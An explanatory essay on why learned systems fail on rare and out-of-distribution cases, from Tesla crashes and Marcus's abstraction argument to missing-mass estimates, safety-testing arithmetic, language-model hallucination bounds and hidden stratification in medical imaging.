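# The outlier problem: why rare and exceptional cases defeat learned systems, and whether better abstractions can handle them

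## What is the outlier problem?

The outlier problem is that systems that learn from examples tend to do well on ordinary cases but fail, sometimes badly, on unusual ones. It affects most of what people now call artificial intelligence, including the software that steers driverless cars and the large language models behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from a vast body of writing. Engineers talk about "edge cases", "the long tail" and "distribution shift", which overlap but differ slightly in meaning. Written rules have a related weakness, because almost every rule has exceptions that its authors did not think of.

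Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has pressed the point since the 1990s against neural networks, the kind of learning program behind nearly all current AI. His *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* takes its main example from a Wall Street Journal video about Tesla crashes. One frame shows an overturned double trailer that a Tesla hit on a freeway in Fontana, California, at about 2:30 a.m. on 5 May 2021, killing the Tesla's driver. Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, explains in the video that the system's examples included no pictures of an overturned double trailer. There were lights, but in unusual positions. "It just didn't know what it was," Koopman says, whereas a person would have seen that something big was in the road.

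That explanation is plausible, though some of it is inference. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Tesla driver in fatal California crash had posted videos of himself* (2021), the California Highway Patrol first announced that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was engaged, then withdrew the statement a day later. The Journal's reporters later had hackers extract raw data from the computers of salvaged Teslas and pieced together 222 crashes. *Hacked Tesla FSD computers disclose alarming raw data on deadly Autopilot accidents*, Notebookcheck's summary of the results, includes the failure to recognise the trailer among the deadly cases, but also reports more mundane faults such as poorly calibrated cameras. The trailer's odd position may not fully explain the crash either, because in 2016 and 2019 Teslas on Autopilot drove beneath tractor-trailers that were simply crossing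 the road, which is a common sight. If anything, those crashes fit Marcus's diagnosis better than they fit a shortage of training pictures. Perhaps the cars had no reliable concept of a large obstacle that applied at any angle.

Marcus argues that current machine learning is "lousy at outliers": it works on cases close to its training examples but fails on cases far enough from them. He attributes this to neural networks having no good way to acquire sufficiently general abstractions. A self-driving car should avoid hitting a tractor-trailer by following a rule such as "don't run into big things", whether or not its training included one lying at that angle.

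His model for such a rule is the English past tense, which he studied with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Speakers have to learn "sang" and "went" individually, but they can put -ed on a verb they have never heard, as in Pinker's example of Yeltsin, who "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev. Marcus and Pinker concluded that the mind uses a similarity-driven network for the irregular verbs and a symbolic rule for the rest. Experiments on small networks in 1998 persuaded Marcus that the failure far from the training examples was systematic, and he has carried the argument over to language models, most bluntly in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*

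Others share Marcus's worry. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, as saying that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Marcus bases some large forecasts on the claim, including that the AI industry will collapse, and these could be wrong even if the claim is right. He has also left some room for doubt. When OpenAI released a broad range of new mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system might be a real step toward general intelligence, or might be a clever use of proof-checking software and synthetic data that doesn't work outside mathematics. Which of these is true matters a good deal, because new mathematics is not in any model's training data.

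### Learning from examples

Suppose a company wants a program that decides whether a car should enter a junction. It records a million approaches by human drivers, storing what the cameras saw and what the driver did each time. The program contains many adjustable numbers, which start at random values. For each recording, the program uses these numbers to turn the picture into an answer, go or stop. A training procedure compares that answer with what the driver did and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the program agrees with the drivers nearly every time. Its numbers now link a green light in the picture to driving on, although nobody wrote the rule "green means go" into the program.

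A system's training distribution is the range of cases it learned from and how often each occurred. Generalisation means correctly handling cases that were not in the training data. A driving program has to do this constantly, since no two approaches to a junction look exactly alike. It has no trouble with a green light at a new junction under slightly different cloud cover.

If a police officer stands in the junction under the same green light and holds up a hand, the driver has to stop. The *Convention on Road Traffic*, the 1968 Vienna treaty on the rules of the road, recommends that a raised arm should mean stop, and it gives an officer's instructions precedence over traffic lights. This is an exception, a case that fits the conditions of a rule ("green means go") but needs a different answer from the one the rule gives. The officer's signal has its own exceptions, since it does not bind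 a driver who can no longer stop safely or who is already in the junction. Notebookcheck mentions a similar real case, in which an analyst on a test drive of Tesla's more advanced driving software had to step in to obey a traffic officer's hand signals.

Exceptions can be common. "Went" breaks the -ed rule and is one of the most common verbs in English. A rare case can also fall squarely under a rule, as the overturned trailer did under "don't run into big things". A car must apply a rule beyond the examples it learned from to avoid the trailer, whereas it must set a rule aside to obey the officer. Marcus's article moves between trailers and verbs so quickly that this difference is easy to miss.

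### Rare in the data, or outside it

The word "outlier" also covers two different relations between a case and the data. Suppose an officer overrides a green light in one of every 100,000 approaches nationwide. The company's million recordings will then include about ten such scenes. This is a rare case, which belongs to the training distribution but seldom occurs in it. A smaller collection could miss it by bad luck. With 50,000 recordings, the probability of having no such scene is 0.99999 to the power of 50,000, or about 61 per cent.

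Suppose instead that the company recorded only in a town where the police never direct traffic. An officer directing traffic is now outside the training distribution. The program might behave the same way in both situations, since it had no officers to learn from in either, but the engineers would need a different fix. If officers were merely rare, more recording of the same kind would eventually capture one. In this town, another ten million recordings would not help, and officers would stay missing from the data until somebody thought of recording somewhere else.

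Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives driving examples of the same distinction. If the data come from dry days and wet days, a road still damp after rain falls in a gap between them, and a frozen road lies far beyond both. His example of a rare case inside the distribution is the Powerball top prize, which is part of the game and the reason people play. The odds of winning it are 1 in 292,201,338 per ticket, so someone who studied the payouts on a million tickets would have about one chance in 300 of seeing it.

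Sometimes everything in the scene is ordinary and only the combination is new. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. The car should stop for the pedestrian, let them cross and then drive on, but it should wait for the worker to turn the sign round. The officer example also combines ordinary things. Recordings from any city will include many green lights, and probably many people raising a hand to hail a taxi or wave to a friend.

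Marcus remarks that people now often call the outlier problem distribution shift, but the two terms don't mean quite the same thing. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system encounters in use and those it encountered in training, and it can happen without any new kind of case. If a city posts officers at every junction for a festival, an officer's raised hand might go from appearing at one approach in 100,000 to one in five, and a previously unnoticed weakness would cause trouble all day. A rare case will also turn up eventually without any shift.

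These definitions can make the claim that learned systems fail on outliers circular. Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, whether or not people would find it odd. This is useful because ordinary things can cause failures. His team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. But he also holds that any mistake by a driverless car, equipment defects aside, is an edge case by definition. "These systems fail on edge cases" would then be true whatever mistakes the cars made, which makes it empty. Marcus's "far enough" from the training examples runs a similar risk unless someone can measure the distance before the failure happens. The claim has content only if the training data determine what counts as an outlier, meaning a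 case unlike most or all of those the system learned from. Some failures will then fall outside the outlier problem. Tech Brew (2026) points out that many robotaxi incidents, such as trouble around school buses, involve situations too common to count as edge cases in the industry's usual sense.

### Why rare cases add up

A reader commenting on Marcus's article objected that "outliers" could imply there are few of them, and preferred "long tail". The long tail is the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of all cases.

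A mortgage start-up ran into the outlier problem when it tried to automate loan approval. Its staff correctly estimated that software could handle at least 90 per cent of the conditions a loan has to meet, weighted by how often each comes up. But most loans still needed a person, because most had at least one unusual feature, even though no single one was very common. One borrower had income from alimony or a side job, another had an ex-spouse on the title, and another was halfway through a roof repair that the appraisal had flagged. Government-backed loans also required extra paperwork.

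The arithmetic behind this is short. If a loan can be odd in n independent ways, each with probability p, the chance that it is odd in at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With fifty possible oddities, each affecting 2 per cent of loans, that comes to 64 per cent. (The figures are only for illustration, and real oddities are not independent.)

The start-up wanted to offer instant answers, which is impossible for any loan that needs a person to handle even one item. That person also needs to see the whole file, because whether one document is acceptable often depends on several others, so the software saves less work than it seems to. A car that needs its driver on one trip in a hundred has the same problem in a worse form. Nobody knows beforehand which trip it will be, so the driver has to come on all of them. The problem is much smaller where a delay does no harm and one person can handle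 the odd cases from many machines.

The problem is also harder when failures are severe. A failure on the road can kill, so the tolerable rate is far lower than for loans, where a failure wastes time. Russell Ong of iMerit, a firm that labels edge-case data, told Tech Brew that many executives would be comfortable with a bar of 99.9 per cent (one failure in 1,000), but that traditional carmakers have learned it is closer to 99.997 per cent (about one in 33,000).

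How much engineers can do about the tail depends on how many kinds of rare event it contains, as well as how often such events occur overall. Koopman (2018), in slides for a NASA workshop, imagines a fleet that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and is then tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the engineers will see each kind about ten times during testing, and with luck they can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, they will see only about 1 per cent of them. Fixing all of those would reduce the overall rate only from one surprise every million miles to one every 1.01 million.

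### More cases or better abstractions

One proposed cure is to cover more of the tail case by case, by collecting, simulating or patching individual situations. For the officer, a company might stage thousands of scenes with raised hands in rain, in gloves and at dusk, and train on those. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes such a programme at a maker of driving systems, which uses generative AI to help find rare failures and turn them into targeted training. This approach is attractive because it needs no theory of what went wrong. How well it works depends on which of Koopman's two fleets is closer to the real world, and on how much each fix helps with similar cases.

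The other solution is abstraction, which means using a rule or concept that ignores particulars and so applies to cases never seen. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann, Marcus gives the example of even numbers, where the concept covers numbers beyond the end of any list. The rule "An officer's signal overrides the light" would likewise cover officers in any uniform and any weather, provided the car can tell who is an officer. But rules can have exceptions. Marcus (2003) says that English speakers freely apply the -ed rule to new verbs, "modulo a set of exceptions", and a learner needs some way of knowing what is in that set.

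People disagree about where the abstractions should come from. Marcus wants to join neural networks to explicit symbolic rules. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already works this way, and points to a conditional at its core with 486 branch points. That conditional is symbolic, but it looks more like a long list of cases than a general rule such as "don't run into big things". Others expect networks to form general concepts by themselves, given enough varied examples. If they are right, collecting more cases is also a way to get better abstractions, and the two approaches are less opposed than Marcus suggests.

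Koopman doubts that either will be enough on the road. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argued that there might be too many different rare surprises for developers to find and fix through test driving, and that cars would have to cope with situations nobody had foreseen. In the more recent *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, he grants that foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks, might handle more of these rare cases, but he does not expect them to make robotaxis acceptably safe on their own any time soon. He proposes that cars rely on people for help. A car faced with the officer would have to recognise that something was wrong, slow down and ask a remote human assistant, but it would not have to work out what the raised hand meant. Even recognising that something is wrong is difficult, because machine learning systems tend to be over-confident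 in the cases they have not learned to handle.

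## How much of the long tail can more data cover?

Koopman's two imaginary fleets differ in how many kinds of surprise they meet, but within each fleet every kind is equally common. In reality, a few kinds of rare event turn up fairly often and a great many turn up almost never. How much a company gains from recording more data depends on how quickly the frequencies drop from the most common kinds to the rarest.

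Words are the best-known case. The most frequent word in a typical English text, "the", occurs about twice as often as the second most frequent, about three times as often as the third, and so on, a pattern called Zipf's law. More generally, a distribution is Zipf-like if the kind ranked i has a probability proportional to 1/iˢ for some exponent s. For words, s is about 1, and a smaller s means a heavier tail. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, found that more than half of the different words in the first 20,469 words of a book occurred only once.

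### Estimating what nobody has seen

The missing mass is the probability that the next case is of a kind never seen before. The Good-Turing estimate of it is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Alan Turing devised the estimate during his wartime work on the Enigma cipher, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a test fleet logs 1,000 odd scenes, and engineers sort them into 44 kinds, 22 of which have occurred only once. The estimated missing mass, which is the share of future odd scenes that will be of a kind not in the log, is 22/1,000, or 2.2 per cent.

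This method works because the next scene on the road is in nearly the same position relative to the log as a scene picked at random from the log is to the other 999. The picked scene's kind is missing from the other 999 only if it occurred once in the log, which has a probability of 22 in 1,000. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, give the exact version: n + 1 times the expected missing mass after n observations equals the expected number of kinds seen once after n + 1. They also show that when the tail is heavy, which is when people most need the method, the ratio of the estimate to the true value tends to 1 as the sample grows.

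We can use the same log to forecast how many new kinds more data would bring. In a Zipf-like tail, the share of kinds seen only once estimates 1/s. Here that share is 22 of 44, so s is about 2. By a formula from Ben-Hamou and colleagues, another 1,000 scenes should then bring about 18 new kinds.

All of this requires independent observations from a distribution that stays the same. An estimate from the town where police never direct traffic could be accurate there and useless anywhere else, because the log contains no sign of officers. The engineers also have to decide what counts as one kind. If they sort more finely, more kinds will have occurred only once and the missing mass will go up.

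### What a tenfold reduction costs

After n observations, a kind with probability p remains unseen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected missing mass, meaning the expected total probability of the unseen kinds, is therefore the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all kinds. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) starts from this formula. A kind much more common than one in n has almost certainly appeared by then, while a much rarer one almost certainly has not. So the missing mass is roughly the total probability of kinds rarer than 1/n.

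In a Zipf-like distribution, the probability 1/iˢ drops below 1/n at about rank n^(1/s), ignoring constants. If s is above 1, the probabilities beyond rank r add up to roughly a constant times r^(−(s − 1)). Substituting n^(1/s) for r shows that the missing mass falls as n^(−(1 − 1/s)).

With s = 2, the missing mass falls in proportion to one over the square root of n. The fleet with 1,000 scenes and a missing mass of 2.2 per cent would need 100,000 scenes to reach 0.22 per cent. If s were 1.25, the same tenfold reduction would take 100 million scenes.

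| Exponent s | Missing mass falls as | Data needed for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−0.67) | 32 times as much |
| 2 | n^(−0.5) | 100 times |
| 1.5 | n^(−0.33) | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | n^(−0.2) | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 | n^(−0.09) | 100 billion times |

Koopman's fleet, with 100 equally common surprises, gains much more from extra data than a fleet facing a Zipf-like tail. Its missing mass shrinks exponentially, so each tenfold reduction takes another 230 million miles, however many the fleet has already driven. With a Zipf-like tail, each tenfold reduction multiplies the total miles needed. A finite list of kinds does run out eventually, and Hutter notes that the error on a real text must in the end fall faster than the power law, but if the list is long enough, this may happen too late to matter.

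Hutter derived this relationship to explain why the error of neural networks falls as a power of the amount of training data, as researchers at Baidu and OpenAI had found. The exponent is usually below one half, which the standard theory of models with a fixed number of parameters does not predict. Hutter's model is a learner that stores every example with its label, answers correctly on any kind it has stored and fails on the rest. Its error rate is therefore the missing mass, which follows a power law in the amount of data when the data are Zipf-like. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, though he believes it captures a true reason for the observed power laws. Vitaly Feldman's theory of why memorising one-off examples can help also starts from a long tail.

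*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) goes further and argues that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on the environment and only secondarily on the learner. This must be right for a learner that just stores cases. But a learner that treats an officer in gloves and an officer in the rain as the same kind of case has fewer kinds to learn, so the length of the tail depends partly on the learner too.

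### Showing that failures are rare

Even if a company's system covers enough of the tail, the company still has to verify that it does. Suppose the system fails with probability F on each trial. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − F)ⁿ, or about e^(−nF), which drops to 5 per cent when nF is about 3. So if n trials pass without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

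The same calculation applies to sightings as well as failures. If 50,000 recorded approaches to a junction include no officer, officers probably appear in fewer than 6 of every 100,000 approaches. The true figure in the earlier example was 1 in 100,000, so the recordings rule out very little.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND research institute, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than just put a ceiling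 on it, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Its successor, Waymo, has now driven well over 100 million without a human at the wheel. Lesser harms are also far easier to test for, because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. A few million miles without an injury would be enough. But the calculation assumes that the car stays the same. Strictly speaking, every software update that changes how the car drives restarts the count, which is a problem for a company that plans to keep patching its software.

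### Rare cases that do the most harm

Missing mass measures probability, and an improbable event can still do enormous harm. In a book excerpt published by Nautilus, computer scientist Hector Levesque illustrates this with an imaginary collection of a trillion numbers. Nearly all of them are small, but 1,000 are around 100 trillion. After ten draws, the average is 100. Around the thousandth draw, a value of one million turns up and raises the average to about 1,000. After a million draws, a value of 10 billion raises the average to 10,000, where it stays until about the billionth draw. Then the first 100 trillion appears and the average jumps to 100,000, which is the true average of the collection.

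Levesque then supposes that each number is a simulated yearly death toll from a new technology meant to replace something that kills 36,000 people a year. After a billion simulations, the technology would look better than what it replaces, but that conclusion would be wrong. The Good-Turing estimate would not help, because the missing mass by then would be only about one in a billion.

The obvious reply is that real losses have a limit. Levesque admits that it isn't clear any technology could kill 100 trillion things. If we cap every number at 8 billion, roughly the world's population, the one-in-a-billion disasters add only 8 deaths to the yearly average. The total is then about 9,000, so the technology is better on average after all. Few people would still accept it, because it carries a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone, but a million or so draws would already have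 revealed that danger.

A limit on losses also makes the rule of three more useful. If the worst possible loss is L, an event that has not occurred in n draws probably adds less than 3L/n to the average loss. For a single car crash, L might be dozens of deaths. L is much larger if one fault can affect every car in a fleet on the same day, and in that case Levesque's warning still mostly applies.

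### Exponentially many corners

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* He describes a fire insurer with monthly revenue of $2.5 million that receives claims of around $5 million once a year, $25 million once a decade, and so on without limit. Wentworth says the insurer's expected loss is infinite, and preventing the yearly and once-a-decade fires would not change this.

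On the most natural reading, his figures actually give a finite total. A $5 million claim once a year costs about $420,000 a month, a $25 million claim once a decade costs about $200,000 a month, and each larger size adds less than the one before. A somewhat heavier tail would make the total infinite. Commenters also objected that no insurer can owe more than the combined limits of its policies. Wentworth agreed that most real losses are bounded, and said that the usual problem is the large number of unrelated rare cases.

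Wentworth's example is a car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new problem. He counts 100⁶, or a trillion, possible trouble spots. This counts each set of six many times, but even the roughly 1.2 billion distinct sets are far too many to fix individually. A space with many dimensions has "exponentially many corners", as he puts it, and fixing the problem in one doesn't fix the others.

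One commenter replied that a large number of possible failures "doesn't make them likely, just numerous", and argued that real failures look more like a car mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. This is a good objection, because the frequencies of the failures matter more than their count. Suppose engineers fix the 1,000 most common of the 1.2 billion problems. If all the problems are equally likely, this removes less than a millionth of the failures. If the frequencies are Zipf-like, only 0.06 per cent of the failures remain with s = 2, and about 15 per cent with s = 1.25. Wentworth answered that a car which fails on a bicycle hasn't reached the long tail yet. He added that humans have backup rules such as "don't hit things", which work even when the object can't be reliably identified. That rule is an abstraction rather than a patch, and it is almost word for word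 Marcus's rule for the overturned trailer.

The same commenter doubted that problems fixed "one at a time" are really so separate, because many odd cases share parts. If a failure that seems to involve six subsystems is due to a bad interaction between two of them, that pair occurs in 3.6 million of the sets of six, and one repair fixes them all. There are only 4,950 pairs, so a company could check every one, given time. If the failure really needs all six subsystems, the repair fixes only that one combination. Nobody in the exchange had data on which kind of failure is more common in cars, and Wentworth's conclusion depends heavily on the answer.

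Another objection was that big technology companies release buggy software, fix problems as they arise and make a great deal of money. Wentworth replied that their bugs seldom kill anyone. He and his critic came close to agreeing that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate falls below some threshold, which is usually very low but differs between fields. Patching can be enough in fields where the threshold is lenient, but high-speed trading is not one of them. In August 2012 somebody at Knight Capital, then the largest high-frequency trader in US equities, accidentally connected a generator of random test orders to the real market. The company fixed the fault in about 45 minutes, but by then it was ruined. Its tests could hardly have caught the mistake, which lay in how staff had installed the software.

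### The same arithmetic in language models

Facts have a long tail too. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the text used to train language models, while a less famous person's may appear once, in an obituary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations, and the paper derives a minimum rate for them from the share of facts that appear only once in that text.

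The result is about base models, which have learned to imitate text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. With at least 99 per cent probability, the error rate is no lower than

singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. This is the Good-Turing estimate again. E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 in the case of birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20 per cent, the minimum is about 18 per cent, less δ. With a million examples and the same singleton rate, it drops to about 8 per cent, less δ, because the correction for chance is much larger.

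Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of them wrong. This is a little loose, because the formula divides by the number of examples, not the number of different facts. In the fleet's log, dividing by examples would give 2.2 per cent, while dividing by different facts would give 50 per cent.

A calibrated model must assign unseen facts about as much probability as they really have. Its training data don't show which of 365 dates is the right one, so nearly all of that probability goes to wrong dates. An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), linked hallucination to missing mass, but its analysis did not include questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

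The bound depends on several assumptions. Two are that the training text contains no errors and that each fact has only one wording; relaxing either would probably make matters worse. A third is that users ask about each fact as often as it comes up in training. The most important is that the right answers are random, so knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help predict the next. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary training should keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its score just by rescaling its probabilities.

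A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood. It avoids the bound by being badly calibrated, since it does not reproduce the range of answers in its training text. The title of the 2023 paper is therefore easy to misread, and the later paper says that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a test of factual questions. One declined to answer 52 per cent of the time and was wrong on 26 per cent of the questions, while the other declined 1 per cent of the time and was wrong on 75 per cent. They were right about equally often, on 22 and 24 per cent, so declining to answer prevented many errors without supplying the missing facts.

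Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link by training very simple language models on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. This slower rise is compatible with the bound because miscalibration rose too. They then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5 per cent of the training examples, which cut hallucination by up to 40 per cent without loss of accuracy. The repetition added no new facts, so it must have worked by moving probability towards facts the models already had.

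None of this applies to cases that follow a pattern. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) note that a model can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, but can give the publication date of *The Shining* only if the date was in its training data. They point out that the 2023 theory leaves almost no room for a model to discover anything, because it treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true.

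Scientific facts are less arbitrary. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then tested them on targets published after the models' knowledge cutoff. In both model families, training sets with more facts that appeared only once consistently led to more correct discoveries. They also led to more errors. If the plausible candidates have an even chance of being true, their theory predicts one false proposal for every discovery.

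## Why do systems trained on averages get rare cases wrong?

Even if a driving company's million recordings include ten scenes with a police officer, the program may not learn from them. Training lowers the program's average error, which ten scenes in a million barely affect.

Engineers measure the error on each example with a loss, a score for how wrong the answer is. If group g makes up a share p_g of the training data and has an average loss of L_g, ordinary training minimises

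p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

A system trained on averages weights each group by how often it appears in the data, which may have little to do with the group's importance. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives the example of patients grouped by which medical tests they have had. Each group's weight then depends on how often doctors happened to order that combination of tests, and it may change as medical practice does.

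Suppose 99 per cent of cases are common, and a system gets 98 per cent of the common cases right but only 40 per cent of the rare ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 98 + 0.01 × 40, or 97.4 per cent. Raising accuracy on rare cases from 40 to 90 per cent would add half a point to the total, almost the same as raising accuracy on common cases from 98 to 98.5 per cent. The improvement on common cases is probably easier, because the system has 99 times as many of them to learn from.

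This explains why a system neglects rare cases when it has to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on another, but a large network often doesn't have to. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a large network on photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most of the waterbirds were on water and most of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The network learned to classify every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images it was right 97.3 per cent of the time on average, but only 60.0 per cent of the time on its worst combination of bird and background.

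By the end of training, the rare group's training error was already zero, so giving the group more weight could hardly have lowered it. But success on the 56 images did not carry over to new ones. Delzer and Bender (2026) give the usual explanation in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. A network can easily overfit a handful of unusual images, so those images do not stop it from relying on a shortcut, such as the background, for everything else.

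### The pull of the common pattern

Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, followed this competition during training on a problem simple enough to show what the network was doing at each stage. The network had to learn a curve that was a sine wave (the rule) except between 0.55 and 0.70, where it was shifted up by 0.8 (the exception). The network had two layers of 128 units and learned from 256 points, about 15 per cent of them exceptional. Sabatelli tracked how far its predictions in the exceptional stretch lay above the sine wave. An offset of 0 meant that the network was following the rule, and 0.8 meant that it predicted the exception correctly.

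The offset was about 0.65 early in training, fell to 0.43 while the network's fit to the rest of the curve kept improving, and then recovered to nearly 0.8. Sabatelli calls the temporary fall overregularisation, which means applying the dominant rule to an exception, as when a child who used to say "went" starts saying "goed". The fall was larger when exceptions were rarer. It was about 0.5 when they made up 2.5 per cent of the training points (about six points) and almost zero when they made up 40 per cent.

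Sabatelli also tried three other curves as the rule. Two produced the same fall and recovery. The third, a cubic combined with a faster wave, produced a fall of only 0.005, so rarity alone does not determine the size of the fall.

The early success on exceptions may be partly an accident of the set-up. In the stretch where Sabatelli measured the offset, the sine wave averages −0.70, so a network that output zero everywhere would have an offset of 0.70 without having learned anything about exceptions. On the curve that showed no effect, the rule averages about +0.48 in the same stretch, so an output of zero would start on the wrong side and have no early success to lose. Training the network with no exceptions would help to settle this, but the lowest share Sabatelli tried was 2.5 per cent. The experiment is better evidence that predictions shift towards a common pattern, and shift further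 when exceptions are rare, than that networks learn exceptions and then forget them.

The network did get the exceptions right after long training. Sagawa and colleagues' results on bird photographs suggest what can happen if training stops sooner. When they cut ordinary training short, average accuracy was 93.8 per cent, but accuracy on the worst group was only 6.7 per cent.

### Outside the training range

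All these networks had at least a few rare cases to learn from. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, tested what happens when there are none. He trained small networks to copy a ten-digit binary number from ten input units to ten output units. A network trained on all 1,024 such numbers learned the task, but one trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, failed on the odd ones. Given a row of 1s, it produced a row of 1s with a 0 at the end. Changing the number of units, the number of layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples did not help. Marcus told Hoffmann that the networks could copy some even numbers they had not been trained on, so the failure was specific to odd numbers.

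He also trained a network to predict the next word in sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". People complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", even though they have never heard the word. The network sometimes predicted "rose" or "tulip", and sometimes predicted no word strongly.

Marcus traced both failures to the way training changes the connections between units. For a connection from unit i to output unit j, the change is

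learning rate × (target_j − output_j) × output_j × (1 − output_j) × activation_i.

Because of the last factor, a connection from an inactive unit does not change. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the network learned nothing about what to do when that input is 1. The target for the last output digit was also always 0, so its connections came to produce 0 whatever the input. The formula for one output unit contains no targets or errors from the others, so the connections into the last output got no benefit from what the other nine had learned about copying.

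According to Marcus, more experience of the same kind would not help, and a network trained on "an X is an X" with 999 words would still fail on the thousandth. He also trained a network to copy all numbers, odd and even, and then to reverse the digits of even numbers. Although the network had seen odd numbers in the copying task, it still could not reverse their digits.

Marcus accepts that the network's answer was reasonable, since the last output digit had never been 1 in training. "Copy the number" and "copy the first nine digits and write 0" give the same answer for every even binary number, so changing how much each even number counts in training would not distinguish the two rules.

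The result depends partly on the networks of the time, which gave each digit or word its own unit and connections. Marcus describes a network that passes the digits one at a time through a single shared connection and copies odd numbers without difficulty. A network that represents the whole number as the activity of one unit can also copy them easily. He objects that these designs build in the copying operation and so are symbolic rules in another form. That objection matters for his question of whether the mind can do without such rules, but much less for an engineer who only wants the right answer.

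Current language models also use the same connections at every position in a text and split unfamiliar words into familiar pieces, so the argument about separate output units does not apply to them directly. Still, when two rules agree on all the training data, only the design of the system and its training procedure can favour one over the other. Experiments on modern models are needed to find out whether their designs favour the rule a person would choose.

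### What an average hides

Failures on rare cases are easy to miss because success is also usually measured as an average. Researchers noticed this in programs that learn explicit rules before they worried about it in large neural networks. These programs often represent a category as a list of alternatives, called disjuncts, joined by "or". Holte, Acker and Porter (1989) drew attention to disjuncts that cover only a few training examples in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*.

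These small disjuncts have a much higher error rate than the others, and later work confirmed this on many datasets. Fordham University's *Small Disjuncts*, a summary of the research, gives an example from a standard dataset in which a program predicts the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. The smallest disjuncts together covered 20 per cent of the correctly classified test cases but more than 90 per cent of the errors. If the program were right 95 per cent of the time overall, its error rate would be about 19 per cent in the small disjuncts and less than 1 per cent in the rest.

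Engineers can count how many examples each explicit rule covers. A neural network trained to recognise a disease provides no list of rules to check in this way, and one diagnosis can include several subpopulations, or groups of similar cases. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied the harm that unlabelled subpopulations can do.

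Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They tested a network trained on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to one without. The overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the network's mistakes noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

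About 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a chest drain, so treated patients dominated the average. The network seems to have relied partly on the drain, which showed that somebody had already made the diagnosis. A hospital would most want the network to find untreated cases, because those can kill.

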